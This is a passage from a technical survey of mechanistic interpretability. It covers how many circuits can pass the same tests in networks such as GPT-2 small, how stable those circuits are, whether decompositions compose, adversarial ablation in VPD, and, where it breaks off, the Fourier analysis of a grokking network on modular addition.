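These counts exclude explanations that differ only by swapping 0 and 1. But many of the 85 circuits probably overlap rather than being separate mechanisms, because a circuit with one extra, harmless neuron counts as a new circuit. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the team added, so the tests have few distinct cases for telling explanations apart.

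The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may be different, but think someone would have to show why.

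### How much a circuit depends on data and settings

Because nobody can list every circuit in a language model, researchers can instead repeat a search under slightly different conditions and see how much the result changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for gradient-based searches in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, subject-verb agreement and predicting a year later than one in the prompt. They measured the overlap between two circuits by intersection over union, which is the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them.

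The team made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, with repeats allowed. The resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.80.

Some of this variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching a connection varied between inputs, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. Gradient estimates of the same effects varied more, often with a standard deviation larger than the mean.

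Changing the search settings had a larger effect. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, two defensible settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections with only three in common, an overlap of 0.086. On the indirect-object task, the overlap fell as low as 0.071, but those circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of sentences. Because they fail as explanations, their low overlap is not evidence that several good explanations exist. The year-task circuits are better evidence because they disagreed with the model only about 20% of the time.

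Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability. More data or better estimates could reduce instability, but non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data. We would expect unstable circuits if several explanations were equally good, but noise could also cause them.

### Two circuits for indirect objects

A direct way to find out whether rival circuits exist is to search for them. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, did so in GPT-2 small, using a method that learns whether to keep or cut each connection. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Training minimised a weighted sum of four loss terms. The first two favour circuits that do the task with few connections. The third favours circuits that the rest of the model can't do the task without, and the fourth is the new penalty.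 On indirect objects, where guessing between the two names would be right half the time, the method found these two circuits:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits shared 96 connections, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. The overlap in heads and MLP layers was 64.2%, so the circuits use many of the same components but connect them differently. Pairs of circuits for eight other tasks had overlaps of 5–11%. Searches in Pythia-160M also found circuits with little in common, though these were less accurate.

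Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has several mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after an ablation. But the last row of the table is hard to reconcile with independent mechanisms. The model without circuit A still has 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 connections, yet it does no better than guessing. Either B depends on the 96 connections it shares with A, or the rest of the model interferes with it. In both cases, B's perfect score in isolation doesn't show that the intact model uses B in the same way.

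The circuits found in 20 repeated searches had only 11 connections in common. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core. But 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly share no connections, and the 11 alone chose the right name more than 90% of the time. Three of them, which form a chain through one attention head, chose the right name 86.7% of the time on their own. Removing those three from the circuits found earlier cut average accuracy to 52.3%. When the team banned the three from new searches, no circuit scored above 80%.

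According to the team, the three connections matter only when the task mixes two kinds of sentence. They split the sentences by the order of the names and searched again without those connections, and this time they found accurate circuits for each order. Cutting any one of the three in the full model also left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, though cutting any two reduced it to about 31%.

The three-connection circuit also shows how a circuit can pass a test for the wrong reason. Wang and colleagues had identified its attention head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to. With its other inputs cut, the head can't select a name, so it probably attends to every token equally. It would then lower the score of "John" twice and "Mary" only once, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. If so, the circuit gets the right answer without the steps that Wang and colleagues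 found in the intact model.

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that if the enormous number of possible circuits exceeds the number of distinguishable outputs, at least two circuits must give nearly the same output. This assumes that the contributions of the connections simply add up. The number of distinguishable outputs also grows exponentially with the number of test sentences, so the guarantee no longer holds when there are enough sentences. The argument shows only that two circuits match each other, and it takes a separate assumption to conclude that they also match the full model.

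### Consistency and specificity

A circuit for a task should contain mostly the same parts from one example to the next and differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* calls these properties consistency and specificity. It measures both in five models with two to four billion parameters, on six tasks that include addition, logic, indirect objects and science questions.

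For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers took the 10% of parts with the highest estimated importance. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these sets. They measured consistency as the share of an example's set that the task's circuit covers. For specificity, they compared the accuracy lost on a task after ablating its own circuit with the loss after ablating another task's circuit. The results, for two ways of estimating importance (EAP-IG and RelP), were:

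| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are consistent across examples, but ablating the addition circuit harms performance on science questions about as much as ablating the science circuit does. Circuits made of neurons are specific to a task, but most of the neurons that matter for one example don't matter for the next. Sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma-2-2B gave results similar to those for neurons.

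Specificity is probably low because an MLP block is too large a unit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by the circuits for all six tasks were MLP blocks. Setting a whole block to zero removes everything it does, including work that every task needs. The overlap may also be a real property of the model. If a model reuses general operations, such as looking up an earlier word, circuits for different tasks should overlap.

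Both levels had exceptions. Ablating only the components of the addition circuit that were absent from another task's circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks. Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect objects had no effect on accuracy.

The two ways of estimating importance also produced different circuits. For the same task, their circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A circuit's contents therefore depended more on the method than on the task.

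### When the comparison itself misleads

Claims that two models share a circuit depend on how researchers measure the overlap. Sheng and Fu trained versions of a 416-million-parameter transformer to write the next step of short logical proofs. They compared the circuits of a dense version to those of a version with 75% of its weights set to zero.

Sheng and Fu first compared the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit. The overlap was 0.67, or about eight heads out of ten. However, many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by their order in the model, which favoured the same heads in both versions. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03. The overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, barely more than the 0.155 expected from random selection weighted by score.

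A random baseline also matters when comparing repeated searches. Two searches in the same model overlapped by about 0.8, but at 75% sparsity, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75–0.77.

Other claims had stronger support. Some components appeared in the circuits for proofs that combine several rules but not in the circuits for single rules. Removing them from the sparse model cut accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on single rules stayed above 99%. This is evidence that these components, as a set, help the sparse model combine rules, but it doesn't show that the two versions share a circuit.

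### From "many circuits pass" to "no circuit is the mechanism"

When many circuits pass the same tests, one of them may still be the network's mechanism. What we can conclude depends on why they all pass.

Different explanations may pass the same tests because the network itself is redundant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which components $A$ and $B$ each copy the input $X$, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ all reproduce the network's outputs, but only $\{A,B\}$ is the whole mechanism. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, partly because of redundant pathways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study of Llama-2 7B in which several pathways write the answer in parallel.

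Alternatively, the tests may be too weak. Chen and colleagues' results support this for indirect objects. Using a different search method, they first required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every word, and the least similar pair from different random seeds had an overlap of 0.34. When they required circuits only to prefer the right name, the lowest overlap fell to 0.064. Many of the rival circuits therefore seem to pass only because the weaker test ignores most of the output. But 0.34 is far from 1, so the stricter test on outputs does not remove all the disagreement.

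Different explanations may also pass the same tests because the network was divided into the wrong parts. Bushnaq and colleagues studied attention to the previous token, which seemed to involve several separate heads, and traced it to one pair of weight subcomponents that span those heads. If some of the heads are enough for a task, a researcher who works with heads could find several circuits that pass, each containing a different piece of the same mechanism. Choosing different parts would remove the apparent conflict between these circuits. A related problem is that circuits made of MLP blocks have low specificity, since one block can contain pieces of many mechanisms.

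Evidence on whether different circuits do the same thing is mixed. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes a study that varied the inputs for a fixed task and found that structurally different circuits carried out the same computation, a pattern the study called "phantom specialisation". *Explanation Multiplicity* measured its own circuits and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. Neither result can safely be assumed for a new pair of circuits without testing.

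### Narrowing the choice

Stricter interventions can rule out some explanations. In the example with two copies, suppose $X$ is 0 and a researcher sets $B$ to 1, which changes the output to 1. The circuit $\{A\}$ wrongly predicts no change because it leaves out $B$. The circuit $\{B\}$ fails in the same way when the researcher changes $A$, so only $\{A,B\}$ passes both tests.

The direction of patching also matters, because researchers who use only one direction can miss part of a circuit. When two components work in parallel, inserting an activation from a changed input into one of them has no effect, because the other still works, but restoring the original activation of either one in the changed run has an effect. When every component in a chain is needed, inserting a changed activation finds components that restoring misses.

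Stricter interventions require more computation, because each extra intervention takes more runs and the number of combinations grows quickly. These interventions can also create states that the network never reaches by itself. In the example, $A$ and $B$ are always equal unless someone intervenes.

Preferring the shortest explanation takes less work, but it often doesn't single out one explanation. For example, $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ are equally small, and both are incomplete. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a completely different explanation.

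Finding the smallest circuit can also be difficult. When two parts cancel each other out, a search that removes one part at a time keeps both. Hadad and colleagues prove that several search algorithms can therefore end with a circuit larger than necessary. A formal measure of description length would make the preference for short explanations more precise, but two explanations could still tie.

Researchers could also report how much their circuits vary. In their study of variance, Méloux and colleagues suggest running at least 100 searches on resampled data and tentatively calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8. They also propose describing a distribution over possible circuits instead of choosing one. Sheng and Fu recommend stating the rule for ties and the random baseline.

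Repeating the search takes many times more computation than running it once, and its results are harder to use than a single diagram. It can also miss other circuits that pass the same tests. When Chen and colleagues changed only the random seed, they found two circuits for identifying indirect objects that overlapped by 18.5%. Penalizing the reuse of components lowered the overlap to 4.1% with no loss of accuracy, so changing the seed alone had understated how much passing circuits can differ.

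### Whether a unique explanation is needed

A pragmatist can accept several explanations, as long as each one predicts or controls the behaviour well enough for its purpose. Wu and colleagues partly relied on this view in the dispute over subspace illusions, arguing that their explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model. Under this view, a researcher might use a circuit of heads to trace the flow of information and a circuit of neurons to disrupt one task with less damage to others.

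An explanation chosen for one purpose may fail at another. A circuit that can produce a harmful behaviour on its own is enough to explain why the behaviour is possible. But a developer who wants to remove the behaviour has to find every way the network can produce it, because the network may still produce it another way after that circuit is removed.

Méloux and colleagues point out that physics also has rival accounts. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different terms but give identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. That comparison is reassuring only for explanations that agree about every experiment, and the explanations based on circuits A and B in GPT-2 small do not. If the model could rely on B alone, it should still work after someone removes the connections that belong only to A, whereas under an explanation based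 on A, it should fail.

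## Why correct descriptions of the parts may not explain the whole

An explanation can fail even when it has no competing explanations and every description in it is correct. Gauderis and colleagues trace this failure to decomposition, which fixes the parts that researchers later describe and test. A decomposition is compositional if the behaviour of the whole follows from what the parts do and how they connect. If it is not compositional, Gauderis and colleagues argue, the later stages "can be locally correct while remaining globally uninformative".

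### A lookup table that passes most tests

Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case of a non-compositional decomposition. For any network, one can make up a separate component for each training input, chosen so that it alone gives the network's output on that input. One then adds a remainder so that the components and remainder sum to the original weights. The result reproduces every training output, but it is a lookup table built without looking inside the network.

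A small example shows what goes wrong. Suppose a network consists of one weight matrix, the 2×2 identity, which copies two numbers from input to output. The data contain only the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A lookup table for this network is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad R=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

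The four matrices add up to the identity. A alone sends (1, 0) to itself, B alone sends (0, 1) to itself and C alone sends (1, 1) to itself, so each of the three matches the identity exactly on its own input.

A researcher might describe C as "the part that handles (1, 1)", and an ablation would support this, because without C the network sends (1, 1) to (0, 0). C alone is enough to handle that input. A and B are likewise each necessary and sufficient for their own inputs. Each component is also simple, with rank one, and the network needs only one per input.

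But the network just copies two numbers independently. A copies the first and B copies the second, so together they give the right output on all three inputs and on new ones, such as (2, 1). The lookup table has no component for (2, 1), and the components it does have all give the wrong output there. C, for example, gives (1.5, 1.5).

Combining C with another component reveals the problem with C. A and C together send (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) to (2, 1), and both outputs are wrong. A researcher with correct descriptions of A and C could not use them to work out what the two do together in the network.

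Counting active components would not have revealed this. The lookup table uses one component on each of the three inputs, while the decomposition into A and B needs two on (1, 1). A method that only minimized the number of active components would therefore select the lookup table.

### When explanations of single inputs can be combined

Bushnaq and colleagues want to explain a model's behaviour on single inputs first, then merge these explanations into an account of a narrow behaviour, such as closing brackets, and eventually of the whole model. Merging works only if the components that explain one input don't disrupt the output on another.

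Suppose the components in a set $S_1$ are enough to explain the output on an input $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ are enough for $x_2$. The union of the two sets should then still give roughly the right output on both inputs:

$$f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\,\sum_{i\in S_1}\theta_i\Big)\approx f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\,\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad f\Big(x_2\,\Big|\,\sum_{i\in S_2}\theta_i\Big)\approx f\Big(x_2\,\Big|\,\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big)$$

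Here $\theta_i$ is component $i$, and $f(x\,|\,\theta)$ is the network's output on $x$ when its weights are $\theta$. In the lookup table, A and B meet this condition, but A and C do not.

Removing all the unneeded components at once would not expose the failure. On the input (1, 0), the lookup table treats B, C and R as unneeded. There are eight ways to remove some, all or none of them:

| Components removed | Output on (1, 0) |
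|---|---|
| None; B; C and R; or all three | (1, 0), which is right |
| C; or B and C | (0.5, −0.5) |
| R; or B and R | (1.5, 0.5) |

Half of these combinations give the wrong output. C and R cancel each other on this input, so the network seems to give the right output as long as both are kept or both are removed.

VPD therefore requires that any combination of unneeded components be removable. The union condition follows because running the network on $x_1$ with the components from both sets combined leaves in some components that $x_1$ doesn't need, which is harmless under this requirement.

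Testing every combination of removals requires checking many more cases than removing everything unneeded at once, which gives only one altered network per input. With $n$ unneeded components, there are $2^n$ ways to remove whole components, and infinitely many if components can also be partly removed. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, about 9,800 subcomponents are unneeded at a typical token.

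### VPD under adversarial ablation

Since nobody can check all these combinations, VPD uses an optimiser to search for harmful ones. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues ran a fresh search on 128 passages of 512 tokens. The optimiser could weaken or remove only what VPD had marked as unneeded. They measured the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the altered model:

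| Steps of optimisation | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most about 10.8, so after 160 steps the altered model is much worse than one that has learned nothing. Random removals had raised the prediction loss by only 0.13. After 20 adversarial steps, the model could still write text that was not complete nonsense.

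Some sets of supposedly unneeded subcomponents matter a great deal when removed together. But researchers may never remove such a set in practice, and Bushnaq and colleagues think that complete robustness would be too much to ask.

Correct descriptions of a network's parts may not explain its overall behavior because superposition creates interference. Suppose a network contains 400 circuits that are inactive on some input, but each still adds +0.05 or −0.05 to the output at random. Their sum is typically about +1 or −1, which the network can tolerate. If an adversary removes every circuit with a negative contribution, about 200 positive ones remain, and together they add about 10. The output is now wrong, even though one could reasonably say that the network was not using any of these circuits.

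To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same settings for all the passages in a batch. Interference differs from one passage to the next, so the adversary has to find a flaw that affects many of them. The results above already include this restriction, so interference on individual passages probably can't account for all of the damage.

How much robustness is enough remains an open question. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest basing the answer on the ablations that people are likely to perform. For example, a developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of biology might ablate the subcomponents that matter only for biology. This should leave the model's knowledge of other subjects intact, but it hardly matters if the model breaks under a combination of ablations that nobody would choose.

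The ablations that matter most for combining explanations are those that keep the components needed on some other input. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a similar restriction to improve the adversary, which would concentrate on sums of subcomponents that are important elsewhere in the batch. Such ablations would test the union condition more directly than the divergences in the table do. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is still unclear whether VPD's decomposition is robust enough for local explanations to combine into global ones.

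### The two routes to an explanation

Gauderis and colleagues approach the same problem through category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the mappings that preserve them. They first separate a model's syntax from its semantics. The syntax is a wiring diagram that lists the parts and their connections without specifying what any part computes, and the semantics assigns each part a function. For the network that copies two numbers, the diagram could have two separate boxes, and the semantics would specify that each box multiplies its input by 1.

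A researcher can then reach an explanation by two routes. They can start from the diagram, label each part, and combine the labels according to the wiring, or they can start from the functions and describe what those functions do. In a compositional interpretation, both routes must give the same result.

Explaining a network from only its diagram or only its behaviour is unreliable. Labels based only on the diagram may have nothing to do with what the parts compute, and two parts with the same function could get different labels. A description based only on behaviour would be the same for any two models with the same outputs, even if their mechanisms differed.

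In symbols, the requirement is

$$I_S = I_C\circ[\![\cdot]\!]$$

where $[\![\cdot]\!]$ assigns each part its function, $I_C$ turns functions into explanations, and $I_S$ turns parts of the diagram into explanations.

Agreement between the routes doesn't make an explanation informative. "A mathematical function" is a correct description of every part of every network. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require that someone who has only the description can rebuild the part's function to within a tolerance $\epsilon$. For every part $f$,

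$$d\big([\![f]\!],\ I_C^*(I_S(f))\big)\le\epsilon$$

where $I_C^*$ is the step that rebuilds a function from its description, and $d$ measures how different two functions are. The researcher decides which inputs $d$ should cover. If it covers only ordinary data, a description can pass and still be wrong about what happens after an intervention.

### Complexity in bits

Many explanations can meet these requirements, and Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest. They split the cost of communicating a model's behaviour into two parts:

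$$L([\![D]\!]) = L(I_S(D)) + L([\![D]\!]\mid I_S(D))$$

Here $D$ is the whole diagram and $L$ is a length in bits. $L(I_S(D))$ is the complexity of the explanation, and $L([\![D]\!]\mid I_S(D))$ is the number of bits needed to correct it to match the model. A vague explanation is short but needs a lot of correction. Gauderis and colleagues limit how inaccurate the explanation may be, then look for the least complex one that qualifies.

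The complexity of a human explanation depends on who reads it, so one approach is to minimise an upper bound on that complexity. The bound is the total number of bits needed to describe the wiring, the function of each part, and a method of translating those functions into human concepts.

Changing the diagram can reduce this total. Gauderis and colleagues call a change a compressive refinement if the model still computes the same function, exactly or within a tolerance, and the wiring and functions together take no more bits than before. They illustrate this with a small linear model that takes 64 input features and identifies an animal and its colour. They charge 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire in the diagram:

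| Decomposition | Wiring | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix for everything | 48 bits | 2,048 bits | 2,096 bits |
| Separate animal and colour parts, with a connection from the animal pathway to the colour part | 160 bits | 1,664 bits | 1,824 bits |
| The same, without that connection | 144 bits | 1,600 bits | 1,744 bits |

The last step saves 80 bits by deleting one wire and eight weights. This leaves the model's function unchanged only if those weights had no effect.

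Gauderis and colleagues write that the exact number of bits assigned to each part matters less than the fact that the total falls. But those numbers can determine whether the total falls. For example, a network that copies $n$ numbers takes $8n^2 + 48$ bits to describe as a single matrix, and $56n$ bits as $n$ separate boxes, each with one weight and two wires. For two numbers, the single-matrix description is shorter, at 80 bits compared with 112. The description with separate boxes is shorter only for seven numbers or more. If wires were assigned fewer bits, it would become shorter at a smaller $n$, although the network's mechanism is the same in every case.

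### What the framework proves

Gauderis and colleagues prove that their total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation. They also show that a refinement doesn't lengthen the total if it saves at least as many bits on wiring and functions as it adds to the translation into human concepts. This follows almost directly from how they define the total.

A further result is that every compressive refinement meets this condition if the code ranks decompositions in order of how hard they are to translate. Most of the difficulty is in choosing such a code, because a researcher would already have to know which parts people find easy to understand.

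The claim that shorter descriptions are easier to understand is a conjecture. It rests on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism, the idea that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn. They also point out that compressing a file into a zip archive doesn't obviously make it easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues say that none of their formal results depend on this conjecture, and that if it is false for some model, compression may not produce a simpler explanation.

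The paper does not test the framework on a trained network, and its animal classifier is an invented example for counting bits. Its warning about non-compositional decompositions is also an argument rather than a measured result. Examples such as the lookup table show that the failure is possible, but not how common it is.

### An experimental test of decomposability

In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) define decompositionality in a way they could test on trained classifiers. They split a classifier into one smaller network per class, each of which scores its own class. The combined prediction is the class with the highest score.

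The split counts as successful if it meets three requirements. The smaller networks' combined prediction must agree with the original network's on at least 90% of inputs near a decision boundary, where a small change to the input could change the predicted class. No two of the smaller networks can overlap by more than 0.5, measured as intersection over union. Each smaller network must also leave out at least 30% of the original network's units.

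Lee and colleagues focus on decision boundaries because ordinary test accuracy can hide differences there. In practice, they used the 20% of inputs for which the original's top two scores were closest. They left the weights as they were and learned which neurons or channels to keep for each class, removing half of them. They also compared this with two existing ways of pruning networks, Wanda and a method based on mutual information. For BERT-small, a small language model, the results were:

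| Data and method | Disagreement near boundaries (limit 10%) | Largest overlap (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, 14 classes, learned selection | 5.2% | 0.36 |
| AG News, 4 classes, learned selection | 21.3% | 0.40 |
| DBPedia, Wanda on single weights | 1.0% | 0.99 |
| DBPedia, Wanda on whole neurons | 38.0% | 0.99 |
| DBPedia, mutual information on whole neurons | 34.9% | 0.87 |

Only the learned selection on DBPedia met all the requirements. Pruning single weights with Wanda gave the best agreement with the original network, but only because it kept almost the same weights for every class. Agreement with the original network therefore doesn't show that a decomposition has found separate parts.

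A good overall result doesn't show that each part is right either. In the successful DBPedia split, the network for one class disagreed with the original on 51% of the inputs in its test. The other classes' scores mostly made up for this, so the combined disagreement was only 5.2%.

Lee and colleagues also tested two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small. With every method, closer agreement came with more overlap, and neither model met all the requirements. The researchers conclude that whether a network can be decomposed depends more on its architecture and how it represents information than on the method used.

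The evidence for this is limited. BERT-small failed on one of its two datasets, so the difference between language and vision models depends on a single success. The team also tried only a few methods, and others might find parts in the image classifiers that these missed.

Their definition is also weaker than that of Gauderis and colleagues. It compares only final predictions, so it tests only behavioural faithfulness, and it doesn't require a description of the parts. Each part is a network that runs from input to output and could be as hard to understand as the original. Splitting a model by class can show that it keeps the information for different classes in different places, but it doesn't divide the computation into steps.

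### How small errors grow

According to Gauderis and colleagues, anyone who can rebuild every part from its description will necessarily recover the behaviour of the whole. This is true if the rebuilt parts are exact ($\epsilon = 0$). But their definition allows some error in each part, and they give no limit on the combined error.

A simple bound shows how much this can matter. Suppose a network has $n$ steps that run one after another, and a researcher replaces each with a version rebuilt from its description. Each replacement is within $\epsilon$ of the original step when both receive the same input. Suppose also that each original step can stretch the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most $L$ (here a stretching factor, not a description length). As in the bound for crosscoders, each step can stretch the error it receives and add up to $\epsilon$ of its own. Starting from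 no error, the total error $e_n$ after $n$ steps therefore satisfies

$$e_n \le \epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1})$$

For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and ten steps, this gives:

| Stretching factor $L$ | Largest possible error after ten steps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 |

The descriptions are equally accurate in all three cases. If each step halves differences, the final error is at most about twice that of a single step. If each step increases differences by half, the final error can be over 100 times as large. These are worst-case figures, since real errors may partly cancel. Even so, the accuracy of the parts does not by itself determine the accuracy of the whole.

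The bound also depends on which inputs the researcher uses to measure $\epsilon$. After the first step, each replacement receives slightly wrong inputs from the one before it. The tolerance has to hold on those inputs, which a test on the original network's activations doesn't cover. In another version of the bound, $\epsilon$ refers to the original activations, but then $L$ has to limit how much the replacements amplify differences between their inputs. A close fit to the original activations doesn't guarantee such a limit.

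### Replacing many layers at once

Replacements can perform well under the conditions they were trained in and worse under others. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of their language model at once, the transcoders overfitted to their training objective, whereas VPD performed better when training and evaluation differed. This may be partly because VPD training alters a random selection of the model's 24 matrices at a time, anywhere from one to all of them, so the subcomponents have to work with both clean and altered inputs.

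The model in that comparison had only four layers. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) studies an 18-layer language model and builds a replacement model in which a cross-layer transcoder stands in for all the MLP layers. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the work, even the replacement model with the largest transcoder matched the original model's most likely next token on only 50% of prompts.

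To explain the original model's output on a particular prompt, the team therefore adds the transcoder's error back at each layer and keeps the original attention patterns. The corrected model then reproduces that output exactly, and the team draws an attribution graph of how its features affect one another and the output.

The corrections are specific to each prompt. Suppose that on one prompt the transcoder predicts 7 where the real layer outputs 10, so the correction is 3. On a second prompt, the transcoder and the layer both output 4, so the correction is 0. Adding the first prompt's correction to the second prediction would give 7 instead of 4.

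Each correction makes the output exact on a single input and is no use on others, like a component of a lookup table. But the same features appear on many prompts and may have the same meaning each time. How far two attribution graphs can combine into a wider explanation therefore depends on how much the features contribute to the output compared with the corrections.

Researchers can use the graphs to estimate how much of an answer is left unexplained. *circuit-tracer*, a software library for the method, includes the errors as separate nodes and calculates their direct effects on features and on the output. If most of the effect on an answer comes from error nodes, the graph has not explained that answer, even though the model with the errors added back reproduces it perfectly. The library also lets researchers test the features themselves by setting a feature to a chosen value and seeing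 how the model's output changes.

Gauderis and colleagues describe a trade-off between replacing layers one at a time and replacing them together. A single-layer transcoder has to match its layer, so researchers can say which part of the original model it stands for, but it can't represent a mechanism that spans several layers. A cross-layer replacement can represent such a mechanism, but it only has to match the model as a whole, so its parts may not correspond to specific parts of the original. To say where in the original a feature acts, researchers then need a further assumption, such as that layers simply add their outputs to the residual stream.

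### Why composition is not enough

Decompositions that compose are easy to find. A network's layers compose with $\epsilon = 0$ by definition, since running them in order gives the network's output, but a list of layers explains very little. Even a lookup table composes if the wiring includes a switch that selects the right component for each input. A critic could reasonably ask what the requirement achieves if such poor explanations meet it.

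A complete explanation requires composition, meaning that the parts together account for the whole network, but it must also meet other requirements. Layers fail these because each layer's function is too complicated to describe briefly. A lookup table with a switch fails because it needs another component for every new input, so its description grows with the data.

A list of correct descriptions is also incomplete if it leaves out how the parts combine. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) gives the example of a medical model in which one part calculates a risk factor from age and another calculates one from blood pressure. Suppose the two factors for a patient are 2 and 3. The model could add them to get 5 or multiply them to get 6, and someone who knew only what each part calculates couldn't tell which.

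Merry and colleagues therefore require a separate description, with its own evidence, for each place where parts combine. An explanation has structural coverage if it describes every part, and compositional coverage if it also describes every combination. They present full coverage of both kinds as enough to show that a model is explainable, but don't claim that every explainable model must have it. They demonstrate the approach by explaining a model of heart disease risk that doctors in New Zealand use. It is a standard statistical model, much simpler than a neural network.

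Parts of a neural network often combine in ways that are harder to describe than addition. Suppose two components each add 1 to a neuron's input when active, and the neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are their contributions. Either component alone has no effect on the output, but together they raise it to 1. "Adds 1 to the neuron's input" correctly describes each component, but a researcher who doesn't know how the neuron combines them would not predict that they affect the output only when both are active.

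Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own explanations. They draw graphs of how strongly VPD's subcomponents influence one another, but the graphs don't show how several influences combine in a non-linear step. Their early results suggest that the combinations may be simpler than in the worst case, though they call this evidence far from definitive.

Explaining the whole through its parts also depends on the network having separable parts. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on each input, and say that otherwise it could not be divided into separable units. In a network that couldn't be divided this way, the only parts that together explain the whole might be ones like its layers, which are too complicated to understand.

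Someone who only wants to edit one fact or detect one topic may not need a compositional decomposition, because an explanation that holds on the relevant inputs could be enough. A compositional decomposition is necessary for combining several such explanations, or for using them to predict the model's behavior on inputs that none of them covers.

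## Finding which stage failed: the case of networks that learn group operations

When an explanation of a whole network fails, the parts, the descriptions or the tests could be at fault. The fault is easiest to find in tiny networks that do exact mathematical tasks, because researchers can check every input. One line of research starts with modular addition, which keeps only the remainder of a sum after division by a fixed number. On a clock, for example, three hours after 10 is 1.

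### Modular addition through the three stages

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these, but got new pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay researchers call grokking.

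For the decomposition, the team used Fourier analysis, which rewrites a pattern as a sum of waves. The embeddings consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and the later parts of the network significantly used only five. These five key frequencies were the parts the team then had to describe.

According to the team's description, the embedding turns each number $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is the frequency. This places the numbers around a circle. If $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$ are the angles of the two inputs, the attention and MLP layers then combine them according to the identity

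$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

and a matching one for the sine. Finally, the output weights give each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is right.

The same method works for addition modulo 5. With $k = 1$, $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, the sum is 7, which leaves a remainder of 2. The scores are:

| Possible answer $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
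|---|---|---|---|---|---|
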